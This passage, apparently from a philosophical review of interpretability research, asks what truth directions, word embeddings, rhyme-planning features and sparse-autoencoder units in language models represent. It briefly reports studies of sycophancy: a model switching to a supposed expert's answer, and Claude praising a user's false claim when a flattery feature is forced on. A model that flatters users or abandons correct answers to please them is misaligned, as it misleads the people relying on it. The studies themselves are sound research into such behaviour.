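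Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, come closer to testing whether models separate statements that are false in every possible world from those that just happen to be false. They found directions that distinguish probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire and yesterday, respectively. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions classified new pairs of sentences at least as well as the probabilities the models gave the sentences. But fire could chill a drink in a world with different laws of nature, so that sentence isn't false in every possible world, and chilling a drink with yesterday hardly makes enough sense to be false. A sum like "2 + 2 = 5" makes sense and is false in every possible world, so it fits neither category. A direct test would look for a direction that separates such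 sums from false statements about cities, while the truth direction classifies both as false.

### Likely text and common opinion

Language models learn to predict text, so a supposed truth direction might track how probable a statement is instead of whether it is true. *The Geometry of Truth* gives good evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. In Llama 2 70B, the truth of plain statements about cities correlated with their probability at 0.85, but for the negated statements the correlation was −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", "France" was still the most probable country. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely final words in nonfactual text. These probes did worse than chance at classifying statements as true or false on datasets where true statements tended to be improbable.

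In Marks and Tegmark's interventions on the 13-billion-parameter model, however, the difference-of-means direction computed from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 for making the model treat false translations as true. They suggest that this is because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 for the translations, but they list the result among their unanswered questions. Probability can also track finer distinctions. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that average improbability alone put sentences in the order probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable, so Lepori and colleagues needed to show that their directions did better than probability.

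*Commonly believed* is harder to rule out. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish it from truth, because they used only simple and uncontroversial statements. Herrmann and Levinstein add other candidates, such as *true and easily verifiable online*. If the direction represents *commonly asserted*, it should misclassify many of the test statements, since hardly anyone has asserted that Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. Someone defending this interpretation would have to change the content to *follows from what people commonly assert*, which is much closer to truth.

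Popular misconceptions are cases where representing truth differs from representing common opinion. If a feature's value is high on a false statement that most people believe, the feature is wrong if it represents truth and right if it represents common opinion. The value alone can't show which it represents, just as the dog unit's response to a fox couldn't show what that unit represented. On theories that look to training, the answer depends on which correlation explains the model's success. Where people repeat a misconception, predicting their text requires keeping track of what they say, and tracking the truth doesn't help. Herrmann and Levinstein reply to a more general form of this worry that a system can track truth as a means to some other goal, as humans do although evolution selected them for reproduction. Their reply is a good reason to think truth directions are possible, but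 it doesn't show that the directions researchers have found respond to truth when truth and opinion diverge.

Fiction raises a related difficulty. Ying and colleagues counted "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, and probes trained on ordinary facts classified such statements well. Frodo did not exist, so a direction for truth in the actual world should have a low value for this statement. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) calls agreement with the real world "factuality" and uses "truthfulness" more broadly, to include agreement with a fictional context. On the broader reading, the direction's content is that the current statement is true in the worlds its context is about. Poulis and colleagues cite a finding that adding a premise before a statement can change how a probe classifies it, which also suggests some sensitivity to context.

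But the direction doesn't follow every change of context. In another of Ying and colleagues' tests, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe should have an AUROC near 0 on this test if it tracks literal truth and near 1 if it tracks the user's expectations. The probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth scored about 0.55, which fits neither.

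### When to call the state a belief

A high value along such a direction might mean that the network believes the statement, or only that it has classified the statement as true for some narrower purpose. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

An internal state that represents a model's beliefs should usually be accurate on matters where the model ought to have true beliefs, because we ascribe beliefs partly to explain the model's success. Truth directions do well on simple facts. But researchers can check accuracy only where they know the answer, so this standard can't distinguish a direction that tracks truth from one that tracks what the scientific community accepts.

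A feature that tracks truth should be **coherent**. If its value is high on a statement, it should be low on the negation, and it should be similar for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Its values on statements joined with "and" or "or" should be consistent with its values on the parts. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so the value should be high on one of those claims and low on the other. The middle layers do much better here than the early ones. However, a feature that tracked truth in some other possible world would also be coherent. If the bridge in our town is open, a feature could mark every statement as it would be in w₂, where the bridge is closed, and so be wrong about the bridge.

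Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion requires the same method of reading the state to work across subjects. They want this mainly for practical reasons, since it would let researchers discover what a model believes about questions they can't answer themselves. The recent evidence is mixed. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained to judge how many of two cities were in a country scored only 0.57 with five cities, while a probe trained on five cities scored 0.82. They also found that, for simple facts, the direction became almost perpendicular to the original when the prompt included a question about whether the statement was correct. Perhaps reading a statement and judging it involve different states. If so, researchers would have to decide which to call the belief.

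**Use.** The model should use the state as one uses a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If we push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, it should recommend something else, such as a newspaper. This is a more demanding test than whether the push changes the model's answer when asked if a statement is true. Ying and colleagues measured how strongly Llama 3.1 8B preferred correct answers to wrong ones on 1,024 factual questions. Most directions specific to one domain slightly strengthened the preference, while the general truth direction slightly weakened it. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture that probes can read, with only the specific directions influencing the answers. If so, the direction that best meets the standard of uniformity would do poorly on use.

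Sycophancy makes the difference between truth and belief especially clear. Ying and colleagues asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. When the model switched to the expert's answer, probes trained on ordinary truths could barely detect the switch. One explanation is that the truth direction doesn't represent what the model believes about its own answers. Another is that the expert had persuaded the model, so there was no lie to detect. Probes trained on the sycophantic cases scored above 0.95, so the activations contain information about the switch. A researcher could test whether the model had changed its mind by giving it a later task that depended on the same fact but not on the expert's opinion, and seeing which answer it relied on.

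## Word embeddings and features that prepare an output

A truth direction can mark "The city of Paris is in France" as true of Paris only if some other part of the network represents Paris. But a language model trained only on text might represent how people use the word "Paris" rather than the city. Its features would then distinguish between ways a text might continue, and a feature could be correct about the text even if what the text says is false.

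### Word2Vec

Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, is a good starting point because it is trained only to predict words. It represents each word as a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, called an embedding. A talk abstract from Umeå University describes it as one of the first widely applied methods of this kind. The embeddings seem to track what words mean, but nobody can read the meaning directly from the numbers.

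In one version, training hides a word and the network has to predict it from its neighbours. For "The ___ sat on the throne", the network averages the embeddings of the visible words to get a vector c. Each word w in the vocabulary also has a second vector, u_w, and the network gives it the probability

P(w | c) = exp(u_w · c) / Σ exp(u_v · c),

where the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. If the hidden word was "king", training adjusts the vectors to make "king" slightly more probable. Words with similar neighbours end up with similar embeddings.

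Suppose the embeddings had only two coordinates.

| Word | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| king | 3 | 1 |
| queen | 3 | −1 |
| man | 0 | 1 |
| woman | 0 | −1 |

Then king − man + woman = (3, 1) − (0, 1) + (0, −1) = (3, −1), which is the embedding for "queen". Real embeddings give roughly this result. People often associate the result with Word2Vec, but Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, credits it to an experiment by Mikolov and colleagues on a recurrent language model.

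Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, argues that embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear, so coordinate 1 would not represent royalty itself. He also separates the content of an embedding from the contents of its features, which in the toy example are the two coordinates. For "king", the 3 in coordinate 1 might mean that the word often appears near words like "throne", and the 1 in coordinate 2 might mean that it appears near "he" more often than near "she". The whole embedding would describe the word's contexts in both respects.

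On this reading, a coordinate's value has truth conditions because the word supplies its subject, much as the name of a function did for Claude's addition feature. The accordant possibilities are those in which people use the word in a certain way, whether or not there are any kings. The content of the 3 would be true even if every monarchy had ended centuries ago, as long as people still wrote about kings as much as ever. It would be false if kings ruled everywhere but English speakers called them "chiefs".

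That seems right for Word2Vec. The network was trained to predict which words people use together, and kings affected its training only by affecting what people wrote. The vector arithmetic isn't evidence that the embeddings represent royalty either, because the words that appear near "king" differ from those near "man" in much the same way as the words near "queen" differ from those near "woman".

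Mallory adds that embeddings are *pushmi-pullyu* representations, Ruth Millikan's term for states that both describe something and direct a response to it. Millikan's standard example is the honeybee's dance, which shows other bees where the nectar is and also sends them there. An embedding would describe a word's contexts and direct the network to favour certain predictions. Mallory also thinks embeddings meet Millikan's conditions for *iconic* representations, because systematic changes to an embedding produce corresponding changes in its content. For example, subtracting 2 from the second coordinate turns the description of a word found near "he" into one of a word found near "she".

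### The case for contents about the world

Large language models also learn by predicting words, so perhaps their features describe only contexts too. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defend a view like this with a thought experiment. Two castaways on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and sends its own replies. The replies may seem sensible, but the octopus has no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts.

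Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that an internal state can be about coconuts if it carries information about them and training selected it for doing so. The information can arrive indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because they learned of it from others. Text likewise carries information about the world, because people who live in the world wrote it.

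Selection is harder to establish, since the immediate task in training is to predict the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model can also acquire other functions, such as describing things accurately. Their clearest example is preference tuning, a later stage of training that makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people prefer. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers only for factual accuracy, and training makes the more accurate answers more probable. An internal state that survives this training does so because it carries information about the facts. The model may still be inaccurate at times, but its internal states now have a standard of accuracy that they can fail to meet.

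They argue more tentatively that predicting text can be enough by itself. There are far more descriptions than situations. If each of 100 situations has 1,000 descriptions, a model that tracks the situation handles 100 cases instead of 100,000. Training therefore favours models that track whatever produced the text. Their main example is Othello-GPT. They expect this to happen only in limited domains, because ordinary conversation has nothing like the rules of a board game.

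The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that preference tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model has content, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having content, and that many simple organisms have contentful states.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, imagines preference tuning that leaves a model unchanged because the model was already optimal. Copies from before and after the tuning would be identical, but only the later one would have states about the world. The case resembles the random copy of the dog classifier, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that identical networks can differ in content because of their histories. But Søgaard's case is harder to accept, because people copy models all the time.

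### Structures that match the world

Søgaard thinks that some of a model's reference to the world comes from its internal structure, as well as from its connections to people. Williams examines this kind of proposal. A set of internal states *structurally corresponds* to a set of things if there is a mapping m from the states to the things, a relation R among the states and a relation S among the things, such that

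R(a, b) holds exactly when S(m(a), m(b)) holds.

On a good map of a country, one dot is above another exactly when one town is north of another. Researchers have found rough correspondences of this kind in language models. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that words for similar colours tend to produce similar activations. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found directions along which activations follow the order of historical events.

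Williams points out that such correspondences are too common to amount to representation. Distances between points in a frog's neural activity could by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies. He therefore requires that the system use the correspondence and that this use explain its success. For language models, the obvious alternative is that the activations match the statistics of colour words, and match the colours only because those statistics do.

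A model could also have a correspondence that it doesn't use. Jack Merullo and colleagues provide some evidence against this for countries and capitals. They extracted the vector that a model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw", then added it to the activations for other countries. This often changed the country to its capital, such as "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", or at least made the capital a more likely answer, although it had no effect in 37% of cases. So the relation between two vectors can affect the output. But the added vector could represent either *is the capital of* or *is the city people name after this country in such a sentence*.

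Williams suggests separating these by using countries where the facts and the statistics diverge. People probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. A researcher could change the model's activations so that Australia was related to Canberra as France is to Paris, then do the same with Sydney and compare the effects. If matching the real capitals improved performance more across many such countries, the model would probably be using a correspondence with the world.

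The researcher would also have to measure performance by the right standard. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about the capital but predicts well what people write. For a model trained only on text, Williams would count the prediction as a success. Such a model could still use the real capitals to make its prediction, for example if it had to write as someone who knows little geography and worked out a plausible mistake from the right answer.

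An experiment by Yida Chen and colleagues comes close to what Williams wants. When they pushed a model's activations away from a city's real coordinates, the model became worse at naming the city's country. Pushing them towards the coordinates helped only slightly. But the models had no preference tuning, and Chen and colleagues scored them on true answers instead of probable text. They also didn't compare the real coordinates with a rival structure from the text. The result is good evidence that the models use something that matches geography, but weaker evidence that they represent geography itself.

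### Facts and the people who judge them

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) rejects both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's arguments for contents about the world. It argues that features in models trained only on text represent statistics on which words occur together, and that after fine-tuning they represent human beliefs instead. An imaginary change of Poland's capital distinguishes the three candidate contents, which concern the world, word statistics and human beliefs. The table shows when each would be true.

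| Possibility | Warsaw is the capital | People believe Warsaw is the capital | "Warsaw" is the likeliest next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital is Warsaw, as everyone knows | true | true | true |
| The capital is now Kraków, but the news hasn't spread | false | true | true |
| Everyone knows about Kraków, but most text is older than the move | false | false | true |
| Everyone knows, and most text is up to date | false | false | false |

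The case for the middle column is that judges reward answers they believe to be true. A model is therefore rewarded for a false answer if the judge shares the mistake, whereas a frog that snaps at a pebble goes hungry whatever anyone believes about the pebble. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects for a similar reason that a language model derives its connection to the world from human raters.

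This is another case of the problem of near and distant causes. The judge's belief is the nearer cause of the reward, but the fact often causes the belief, especially if the judge looked it up. Teachers also mark answers according to what they believe, and we don't conclude that a pupil who learns that Warsaw is the capital of Poland has a belief about her teacher. So the use of human judges doesn't by itself show that features represent human beliefs. The argument is stronger where the judges are systematically wrong, because the facts then don't explain which answers training rewarded.

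Training could also depend less on judges. Looking back on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention newer models that control robots and learn from combinations of images, language and actions. If such a model represents a cup as further left than it is, the gripper will miss the cup regardless of what people believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's contents may be partly "alien" and match no human concept, in which case none of the columns would be quite right.

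Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, proposes that a language model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers have constructed. That claim is about the whole model, used as scientists use models, so a feature inside the model could still be about Poland. On the deployment view in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained only to predict tokens. Its features could then be about the capital of Poland without any preference tuning. But the same reasoning would apply to the octopus once the castaways used it to find coconuts, and many people will therefore doubt that such content belongs to the octopus itself.

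The answer can differ from feature to feature. Word2Vec's coordinates probably describe text, Othello-GPT's features for board squares probably describe a board, and a chatbot may have features of both kinds.

### A rhyme planned in advance

On any of these views, some features concern text, specifically the text that the model is about to write. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found several such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A cross-layer transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what the network's layers compute.

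When Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one group of features stood for Texas, and a later group, which Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say Austin", promoted the word "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The Texas features seem to supply information about the question, while the "say Austin" features seem to prepare the answer.

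In their experiments on poems, features prepared an output further in advance. They asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude was more likely to end the line with "habit", and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make Claude end the line with "green" by activating a feature for that word, but only if they did so at the line break.

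They then activated the feature for either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. Without such interventions, they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or the transcoder may have missed the relevant features.

Suppose the content of the "rabbit" feature at the line break is that the next line ends with "rabbit". The possibilities that accord with this content are centred ones, in which the line after the marked place in the text ends with "rabbit". But two very different states could have this content.

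| Second line | Prediction that it ends with "rabbit" | Instruction to end it with "rabbit" |
|---|---|---|
| His hunger was like a starving rabbit | true | carried out |
| His hunger was a powerful habit | false | not carried out |

A belief that the bridge is open and a desire that it be open divide the possibilities in the same way, so Jackson's criterion extends naturally from beliefs to desires. For a desire or an instruction, the possibilities it picks out are its *satisfaction conditions* rather than truth conditions, since an instruction that nobody carries out isn't false. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective writes down everything he buys. The two lists may contain the same words, but if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective has to correct his list, while the shopper has to change what is in the basket.

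The feature by itself may have neither kind of content. The "green" feature was also active on the word "green" in many other contexts, including misspellings. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found the same in Qwen-3, a family of open models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model had features for "accountant" that led it to write "an" instead of "a", but these features seemed to represent the word wherever it occurred. So the feature may contribute only a word or a concept, and its activity at the line break may add that the line will or should end with that word or concept. Lindsey and colleagues list a line ending with "a timid hare" among the successes for "rabbit", which is slight evidence that the feature represents a concept rather than a word.

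### Carrying a rhyme and using it

Hanna and Ameisen argue that decoding a future word from a model isn't evidence that the model planned it. A probe can predict the later outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even if the model plans nothing. For planning, they require an internal state that causes the later word and also shapes the words before it to fit. The "accountant" features met both conditions, but even the larger Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead when writing couplets.

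Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that an activation can carry information that has almost no effect on a model's output. In the largest model they tested from each of three families, a probe could decode the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break. They then replaced that activation with one from a prompt with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line took the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect. It would have been wrong to label the activations in those two models as planned rhymes, even though a probe could decode the rhyme from them.

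In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report planning in 23 open models, some with as few as a billion parameters, which only appears to contradict this. They changed the activation at a single position near the end of the first line, which affected both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In one case, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". But they allowed the position to be either the line break or the last word before it, and for most models the last word worked.

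An effect at the last word is weaker evidence that the feature is an instruction. The activation there might represent that the first line ended with a certain sound, and later steps might use this information to choose a rhyme. Changing the activation would then give the model a false description of the first line, and the new rhyme would fit that description. Steering could therefore succeed even if the feature has truth conditions.

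Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, found that activating a feature for "around" in Gemma 2 2B raised the probability of that word from almost zero to 0.457, but only at the final position of the prompt, where just the rhyme word was missing. Jacopin added in a July 2026 note that changes at the line break have no effect in the two small models he studied. A feature that promotes the next word may be preparing an output, but there are no intervening words that a plan could affect.

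### Telling a prediction from an instruction

The effect on intermediate words suggests that the feature works as an instruction, because the model wrote "like a starving" leading up to "rabbit". But this evidence is hard to interpret because a language model's next word comes from its own predictions, so a prediction that the line will end with "rabbit" can cause the line to end that way. A good test needs a case in which the prediction and the text can differ.

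A researcher could activate the "rabbit" feature at the line break and then supply the words "His hunger was a powerful" herself. If the feature works as a prediction that the line will end in "rabbit", these words are evidence against that prediction, and the model should switch to "habit". If it works as an instruction, the model should still steer the line towards "rabbit", perhaps by adding more words first. She could also compare lines the model writes with lines a user has already written. A prediction is useful in both cases, but an instruction about how to end the line is useful only when the model is writing the line. Strong planned-word features at line breaks in the user's poems would therefore be evidence that these features work as predictions.

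Training history also bears on the question. When a model learns from existing poems, the text is fixed, so if the poet wrote "habit" and the model favoured "rabbit", training changes the model, just as the detective corrects his list. That gives the feature truth conditions about what the poet wrote. In preference tuning, people judge lines the model writes, and training rewards features that help produce good ones. This is a reason to give those features satisfaction conditions. A feature shaped by both stages might have both kinds of condition.

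That would make it a pushmi-pullyu representation, like Mallory's embeddings. But Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that teleosemantic theories that treat simple representations as pushmi-pullyu states have to treat all representations that way. If he is right, the label doesn't distinguish the "rabbit" feature from the Texas feature, and we need evidence about how the network uses each one.

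Arithmetic provides some evidence of this kind. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 tended to promote the answer "9", but other features responded to the multiplication and led Claude to use the 9 as an intermediate step. A state that only meant "write 9" would have been little use for that step. The content *the sum is 9* explains both effects, because that fact is relevant whether 9 is the answer or a step towards it.

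A feature for sycophantic praise is harder to classify. Templeton and colleagues found one in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on extravagant compliments. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Claude normally pointed out that the saying already existed. When they forced the feature to a high value, Claude praised the user's brilliance instead. The feature's activity might be an instruction to flatter the user. It might also mean that the present text is flattering, in which case Claude might have continued with more flattery because such texts usually continue that way.

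The steering experiment fits both interpretations, since each predicts more praise. A better experiment would give Claude a plain business letter, force the feature on, and ask whether the letter was flattering. If the feature describes the text, Claude should tend to answer, wrongly, that it was. If the feature is an instruction to flatter, Claude should correctly answer that it wasn't, but compliment the user on the question.

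## Sparse autoencoder features that split and absorb one another

Any test of the sycophantic praise feature starts with a unit that an autoencoder picked out. An autoencoder of a different size, or one trained from a different random starting point, might have picked out something else. For example, one autoencoder might have a single unit for women's names, while another has a unit for "Lily" and a second unit for all other women's names. If individual features have truth conditions, we need to know which truth conditions each of these units has.

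### How sparsity changes the features

The training penalty on activity favours units that can reconstruct the model's activations with few units active at once, and these needn't match the concepts a person would list. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six units can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two units. With nine units, it can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only the "blue square" unit. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* to explain what researchers call composition.

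In splitting, several narrow units replace a broad one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one unit in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B that was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Sparsity encourages splitting too. If the units for commas, full stops and question marks each include the direction that all punctuation shares, the autoencoder doesn't need a general punctuation unit, and a comma activates one unit instead of two.

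In absorption, the general unit remains but is inactive on some of the cases it should cover. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activation is (1, 0) on "Anna" and "Mary", (1, 1) on "Lily" and (0, 0) on "Tom". The first number is 1 when the name is a woman's, and the second is 1 when the name is "Lily". Two different pairs of units can rebuild these activations perfectly.

| Autoencoder | Directions of the two units | Values on "Mary" | Values on "Lily" | Total activity on "Lily" |
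|---|---|---|---|---|
| without absorption | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| with absorption | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 |

The second autoencoder's "Lily" unit includes the direction for women's names, so the general unit no longer has to activate on that name. Many autoencoders require every direction to have length 1, which would raise the value of the "Lily" unit to about 1.41, still less than 2.

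Chanin and colleagues produced the same effect by training an autoencoder on artificial data with four features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the first feature's unit became inactive whenever the second feature was present, and the second feature's unit combined both features' directions. The other two units were unaffected.

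They also found a clear case in Gemma 2 2B. One unit seemed to represent that a token starts with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a unit for that word was active instead. The "short" unit's direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with a probe for "starts with S" as the first unit's, but the "short" unit was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. When they asked the model for the first letter of "short", switching off the "short" unit had by far the largest effect on its answer. The effect disappeared once they removed the S direction from that unit. So the model still had and used the information that "short" starts with S, although the unit that seemed to represent this was inactive.

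Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports average rates of up to about 0.35, with more absorption in larger and sparser autoencoders. It also notes that the proof that absorption lowers the training penalty covers only one simple family of autoencoders and doesn't show that the best possible autoencoder would absorb. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains absorption more generally. Training tends to preserve a feature if the others can still take their usual range of values when it is off. "Woman's name" fails this condition because "Lily" must be off whenever "woman's name" is off.

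### Anna, Mary, Lily and Tom

Suppose the marked place in a text always contains one of these four names, and "Lily" always names a woman. The centred possibilities then fall into four groups, one for each name. If we take each unit's content to be true in the groups where the unit is active, the units divide the possibilities as follows.

| Name at the marked place | General unit without absorption | General unit with absorption | "Lily" unit | Either of the last two |
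|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | true | true | false | true |
| Mary | true | true | false | true |
| Lily | true | false | true | true |
| Tom | false | false | false | false |

The union of the two units in the absorbing autoencoder is the division we expected from a single unit for women's names. If splitting also gave "Anna" and "Mary" their own units, the general unit would no longer activate, and the expected division would be the union of the three single-name units.

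Absorption also loses no information about the name. The content *this name is "Lily"* excludes the possibility that the name is "Tom", so anyone who knows that the "Lily" unit is active can tell that the name is a woman's. But the union gives the right result only if the narrow unit is active only on instances of the broad concept. If the "Lily" unit were also active on the flower, the union would include passages about gardening.

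It is less clear whether the general unit makes a mistake by staying inactive on "Lily". It does if its content is *woman's name*, but not if its content is *woman's name other than "Lily"*. This resembles the choice between *dog* and *dog or fox*, except that here training did favour the odd case, because the autoencoder's penalty is lower when the unit stays inactive. If content depends on what training rewarded, the autoencoder's training therefore supports the content with the exception.

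But the language model's later layers take the activation as input, not the autoencoder's units, because the autoencoder isn't part of the model. The activation's first number is 1 for all three women's names and 0 for "Tom". The general unit's direction is (1, 0) in both autoencoders, so the exception comes entirely from how the absorbing encoder computes the unit's value. The exception disappears if we identify the feature with the direction and measure how far each activation lies along it. That is a good reason to ask what the model's direction represents before asking about the unit, at least when the two give different results.

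Absorption also suggests that a feature's value of zero is neither true nor false by itself. If zero meant that a name is *not* a woman's, it would be false of "Lily" while the model still treated Lily as a woman. Absorption may also explain some of the misses that Tian and colleagues measured, with a more specific unit active instead of the one they were testing.

### Looking for one correct list

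Researchers could avoid these choices if every good autoencoder eventually found the same features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller parts). They tested eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 units on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and two with 16,384 and 32,768 units on Gemma 2 2B.

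To test for completeness, they moved units from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. A unit that made the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions more accurate had supplied missing information, while one that made them less accurate mostly repeated information that was already there. They found both kinds of unit. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 units had a unit for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the smaller autoencoder, which had 768 units.

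To test whether an autoencoder's directions could be broken into smaller parts, researchers trained a second autoencoder on them. It had 2,304 units and represented each of the 49,152 original directions with about four of those units. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given such a list and five of the original directions picked the right direction 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

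This is good evidence that many directions share parts, but weaker evidence that their *contents* have those parts. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The German astronomer Johann Encke also fits nearly every item on the Einstein list, so the items together don't pick out the possibilities in which a passage is about Einstein. Leask and colleagues note that they studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders. They conclude that researchers should choose an autoencoder's size to suit the task.

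Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had a close match in the other autoencoder. For a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. When they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia 160M, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these features were interpretable, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

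The latest results give more support to features, though not to a unique list of them. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing with another seed. That is much higher than 30%, but their autoencoders had only 16,384 units, and Paulo and Belrose had found more overlap in smaller autoencoders. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The stable ones contributed most to reconstructing the activations, while the unstable ones tended to respond to rare fragments of words. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still reports that often fewer than half of the features reappear when the seed changes.

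Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of activation space. Much of the disagreement between seeds seems to come from using different sets of directions to describe that region, just as someone can describe the points on a plain by how far north and east they lie, or by how far north-east and north-west.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats agreement between training runs as necessary for recovering a model's true features, if the model has any. Agreement can't be sufficient, because many autoencoders might all learn the same feature that leaves out "Lily".

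### Autoencoders inside autoencoders

A change to the training can prevent much of the absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) divided the units into nested groups. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 units had to reconstruct the activations by themselves, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. If the unit for women's names is in the first group and the "Lily" unit is only in a later one, leaving the general unit inactive on "Lily" would make the first group's reconstruction worse, because that group can't use the "Lily" unit.

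They compared the method with an ordinary autoencoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active units per token.

| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Matryoshka autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Units needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

In a small language model trained on children's stories, an ordinary sparse autoencoder with 300 units had one that responded to "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 units, the corresponding unit no longer responded to "Lily". A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 units kept a general unit that covered all these words, alongside separate units for "Lily" and "Sue". Matryoshka autoencoders took about 50% longer to train than ordinary ones.

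The method is now in wider use. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models use it. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that it doesn't guarantee that every training run will produce the same features, and *Tree SAE* (2026) objects that it doesn't identify which specific features belong under which general ones.

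The improvement also tells us only so much about content, because the nested training is designed to favour general units. A unit for women's names that includes "Lily" is easier to interpret, but any reason to think that the model groups the three names together has to come from the model itself. Bussmann and colleagues have some evidence of this kind. When they put the reconstructed activations back into Gemma, it often predicted text about as well with the Matryoshka reconstructions as with the ordinary ones, even though the Matryoshka reconstructions were less accurate. They suggest that the Matryoshka features may be closer to those the model uses.

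### Grindrod on the parts of word meanings

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues against the view that features are the basic parts from which a model builds the meanings of words. On that view, the meaning of "king" could consist of *masculine*, *royal*, *leader* and *head of family*, each to some degree, and we might expect there to be one correct list of features.

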